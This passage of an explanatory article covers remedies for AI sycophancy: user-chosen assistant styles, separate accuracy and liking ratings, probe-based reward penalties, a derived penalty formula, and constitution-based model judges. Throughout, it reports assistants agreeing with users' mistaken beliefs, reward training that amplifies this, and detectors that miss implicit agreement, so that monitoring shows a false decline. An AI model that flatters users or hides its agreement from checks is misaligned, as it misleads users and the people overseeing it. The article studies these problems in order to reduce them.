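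Correcting users can also raise long-term satisfaction while lowering retention. Suppose ten in a hundred corrected users leave in annoyance and the other ninety come to value the correction. Average satisfaction among the remaining users will be higher than if the AI had agreed with them, but retention will be lower. A developer has to decide in advance which measure takes priority, or they will probably choose whichever is more convenient.

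### Letting users choose the style

OpenAI responded to the complaints of April 2025 partly by promising a choice of personalities. This would help with corrections if people who had tried several styles came to prefer one that challenges them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 500 people. Each participant described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with the agreeing, the neutral and the challenging assistant, which were unlabeled and came in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to.

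Even when people could compare the three assistants side by side, which the experiments by Cheng and colleagues had not tested, 54.6% picked the agreeing one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. But 45.4% chose one of the other two, so a developer who gave everyone the majority's choice would ignore a large minority. Each conversation lasted only three rounds, which is little time to judge how good an adviser is.

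Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose from a menu of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that the remedy has to come mainly from how developers build the model. They suggest testing whether warnings or prompts to reflect would change users' choices. Cheng and colleagues make a similar suggestion based on "inoculation" against misinformation, which teaches people about a manipulative technique before they encounter it.

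### Separating accuracy from liking

People who chose the agreeing assistant were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

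This suggests that a single rating mixes several judgments, and that agreeing improves only some of them. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the agreeing or the neutral assistant, then rated four kinds of support separately. The table gives the agreeing assistant's advantage in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | Advantage of the agreeing assistant |
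|---|---|
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | +0.73 |
| Emotional: understanding and care | +0.54 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | +0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | +0.07 (not significant) |

Splitting the rating question almost removed the reward for agreement on the informational scale, which is closest to an adviser's purpose. The wording matters, because "helpful" sounds just as practical, but ratings of helpfulness still favored the agreeing assistant in the three-week trial. A developer who trained on the informational score alone would at least have rewarded validation far less.

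Asking raters better questions does not help when they don't know whether a factual claim is true. The accuracy score then has to come from somebody else, preferably somebody who can look up the claim.

The earlier example, in which one person in five holds a misconception, shows how much this could matter. Users who hold it choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and randomly picked annotators choose it 42% of the time. Training on the users' ratings at an optimization pressure of 1 would raise a model's rate of agreement with the misconception from 20% to 37%, while training on the annotators' ratings would lower it to 15%. If four people in five held the misconception, training on annotators' ratings would raise the rate to 30%. These numbers are based on invented preferences, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested the conjecture behind the calculation.

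Independent raters can still be misled by persuasive falsehoods, as annotators often were in the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Experts with sources should do better if they have enough time for each answer. Checking a launch date takes a minute, but checking a claim about diet could take an afternoon, and no source would settle the question about the wedding.

A developer who has both scores must still decide how to combine them. Suppose users would give the wrong paragraph a liking score of 4.0, a blunt correction 3.0 and a considerate correction 3.6. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.3 for accuracy, the totals are 4.0, 3.3 and 3.9, and the wrong paragraph still ranks first. If the developer instead discards inaccurate answers and ranks the rest by liking, the considerate correction ranks first. The developer can then use the ratings to train a model in how to correct people,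 which users are well placed to judge, but not in whether to correct them. This rule depends on a reliable accuracy check, though. If a checker wrongly failed answers that agree with a user who is right, the model would learn to argue with people for no reason.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

When the ratings already exist, a developer can leave them alone and adjust the score that the reward model learned from them. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried this on open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell sycophantic answers from others inside the reward model. Then they subtracted its output from the reward:

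corrected reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. It was chosen so that the penalty typically varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward, so the original reward had more influence.

The researchers asked a model to comment on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked the poem and sometimes that the user disliked it. A model that judges only the poem should be equally positive in both cases. They generated up to 32 comments for each request and kept the one with the highest reward score. Choosing from more comments made the praise depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, and less with the corrected reward.

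The experiment concerned praise for poems, which is quite different from correcting a launch date. Papadatos and Freedman used the corrected reward to choose among finished answers, not to train a model. They warn that probes can be brittle and that the method requires access to the reward model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading assistants. They leave for later work how much such a penalty would reduce an assistant's general quality.

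Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the penalty should be. Their aim is modest. After training on ratings, the model should agree with false claims no more often than before. They take all the models that meet this condition and look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so that everything else the ratings taught survives as far as possible. They prove that there is exactly one such model, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting this amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a mistaken prompt:

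λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

Here r is the reward, β is the optimization pressure, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If m₀ is larger than m₁, the logarithm is negative and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, raters chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and answers of the same kind all had the same score. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^(β × reward gap), so at any pressure the penalty equals the reward gap, which is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, and exactly cancels the raters' bias. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. Without the penalty, training at a pressure of 10 would raise that to 65%.

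When scores vary, the right penalty depends on the pressure. In the example with a few excellent corrections, agreeing answers scored 0.85 higher on average than corrections. The formula gives a penalty of 0.33 at a pressure of 1 but none at a pressure of 2, where the excellent corrections are favored without it. A penalty tuned on a small training run could therefore be wrong for a larger one.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the result might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all mistaken prompts, which stops average agreement from rising. Agreement can still differ widely between prompts. Suppose again that raters favor agreement 55 to 45 on 35% of prompts, and favor correction by the same margin on the rest. At a pressure of 10, training raises average agreement from 20% to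 25%, and a single penalty of about 0.05 brings it back to 20%. But the model would then agree 53% of the time on prompts where raters favor agreement, and 2% of the time on the rest.

The penalty is also hard to apply because it requires knowing when the user is mistaken and reliably detecting agreement. Penalizing all agreement would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model as judge, a small trained classifier or a probe like the one above. They expect all of these to make mistakes, since an answer can endorse a claim by omission, and training tends to reinforce whatever agreement the detector misses.

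In the same example, suppose the detector recognizes 80% of the starting model's agreeing answers and misses the other 20%, perhaps because they endorse the claim only by implication. The developer applies the penalty of 0.20 to the answers the detector recognizes and trains at a pressure of 10.

| | Answers that agree with the mistake | Answers the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 16% |
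| After training, no penalty | 65% | 52% |
| After training, with penalty | 36% | 13% |

The penalty prevents much of the increase, but agreement still nearly doubles, and the detector now misses about two-thirds of it. A developer who watched only the detector would think agreement had fallen from 16% to 13%.

Shapira and colleagues proved their result mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty. They think a good detector would make sycophancy relatively easy to reduce, but that it is unclear whether this can be done without losing the other benefits of training on preferences. Their penalty also only keeps agreement at its level before preference training, which was often high in the open models that Yang and colleagues measured. To lower it in such models, a developer would need a larger penalty or better training data.

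### Written principles and model judges

The remaining option is to rely less on human ratings. A developer can write a document that sets out an assistant's intended values and behavior, have a language model generate or grade answers according to it, and train on the results. Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports such methods, because the bias they describe comes from people's preferences. According to Sharma, McCain and colleagues, developers now often add training data generated from these documents, which are called specifications or constitutions.

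Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, not just to please users, discourages harmful deference. By this they mean answers that could distort the user's beliefs, make a value judgment for them or take over a personal decision. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give such answers, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then gave 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 labeled the deferential ones. The reward model, which was about the size of Sonnet 4.5, picked the answer it scored highest from increasingly large sets of these answers.

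For comparison, the researchers also computed how the share of deferential answers would change if the selector always avoided them or always chose them. With the actual reward model, choosing from more answers left the share roughly where it started. This is better than the thumbs ratings in the same paper would suggest, since users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with a potential for such harm. But a reward model meant to favor honesty might have been expected to lower the share, and this one did not. The flat average might also hide a preference for deference on some prompts and against it on others, as in the reward models that Shapira and colleagues measured.

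The test is only partly about corrections, because the published curve combines prompts that ask the assistant to confirm a claim with prompts that ask what to do. When the user asks for a moral verdict, the grader counts any direct answer as deferential and gives better scores to answers that return the question to the user. Telling the user outright to go to the sister's wedding could therefore count against the assistant as much as telling them to stay away. The grader was also noisy, and sometimes scored answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Anthropic's models wrote the prompts, answered them and graded the answers, so the test would not reveal a flaw they share.

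Model judges can fail in other ways too, as Meta's empathy rubrics and the filters in the simulations by Williams and colleagues did. In the Tesla case, a judge has one advantage over the user because it doesn't share the user's belief about the date and can look it up. It has no such advantage in a family quarrel, where it has only what the user chose to tell it.

Meta gave the noise in signals from users of its chat characters as a reason for caution with clicks. In research published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that thumbs ratings could create bad incentives if a developer trained preference models on them. They call for preference models that treat the user's long-term empowerment as a separate training signal. They don't specify how to measure it, and any measure would have the same difficulties as follow-up ratings.
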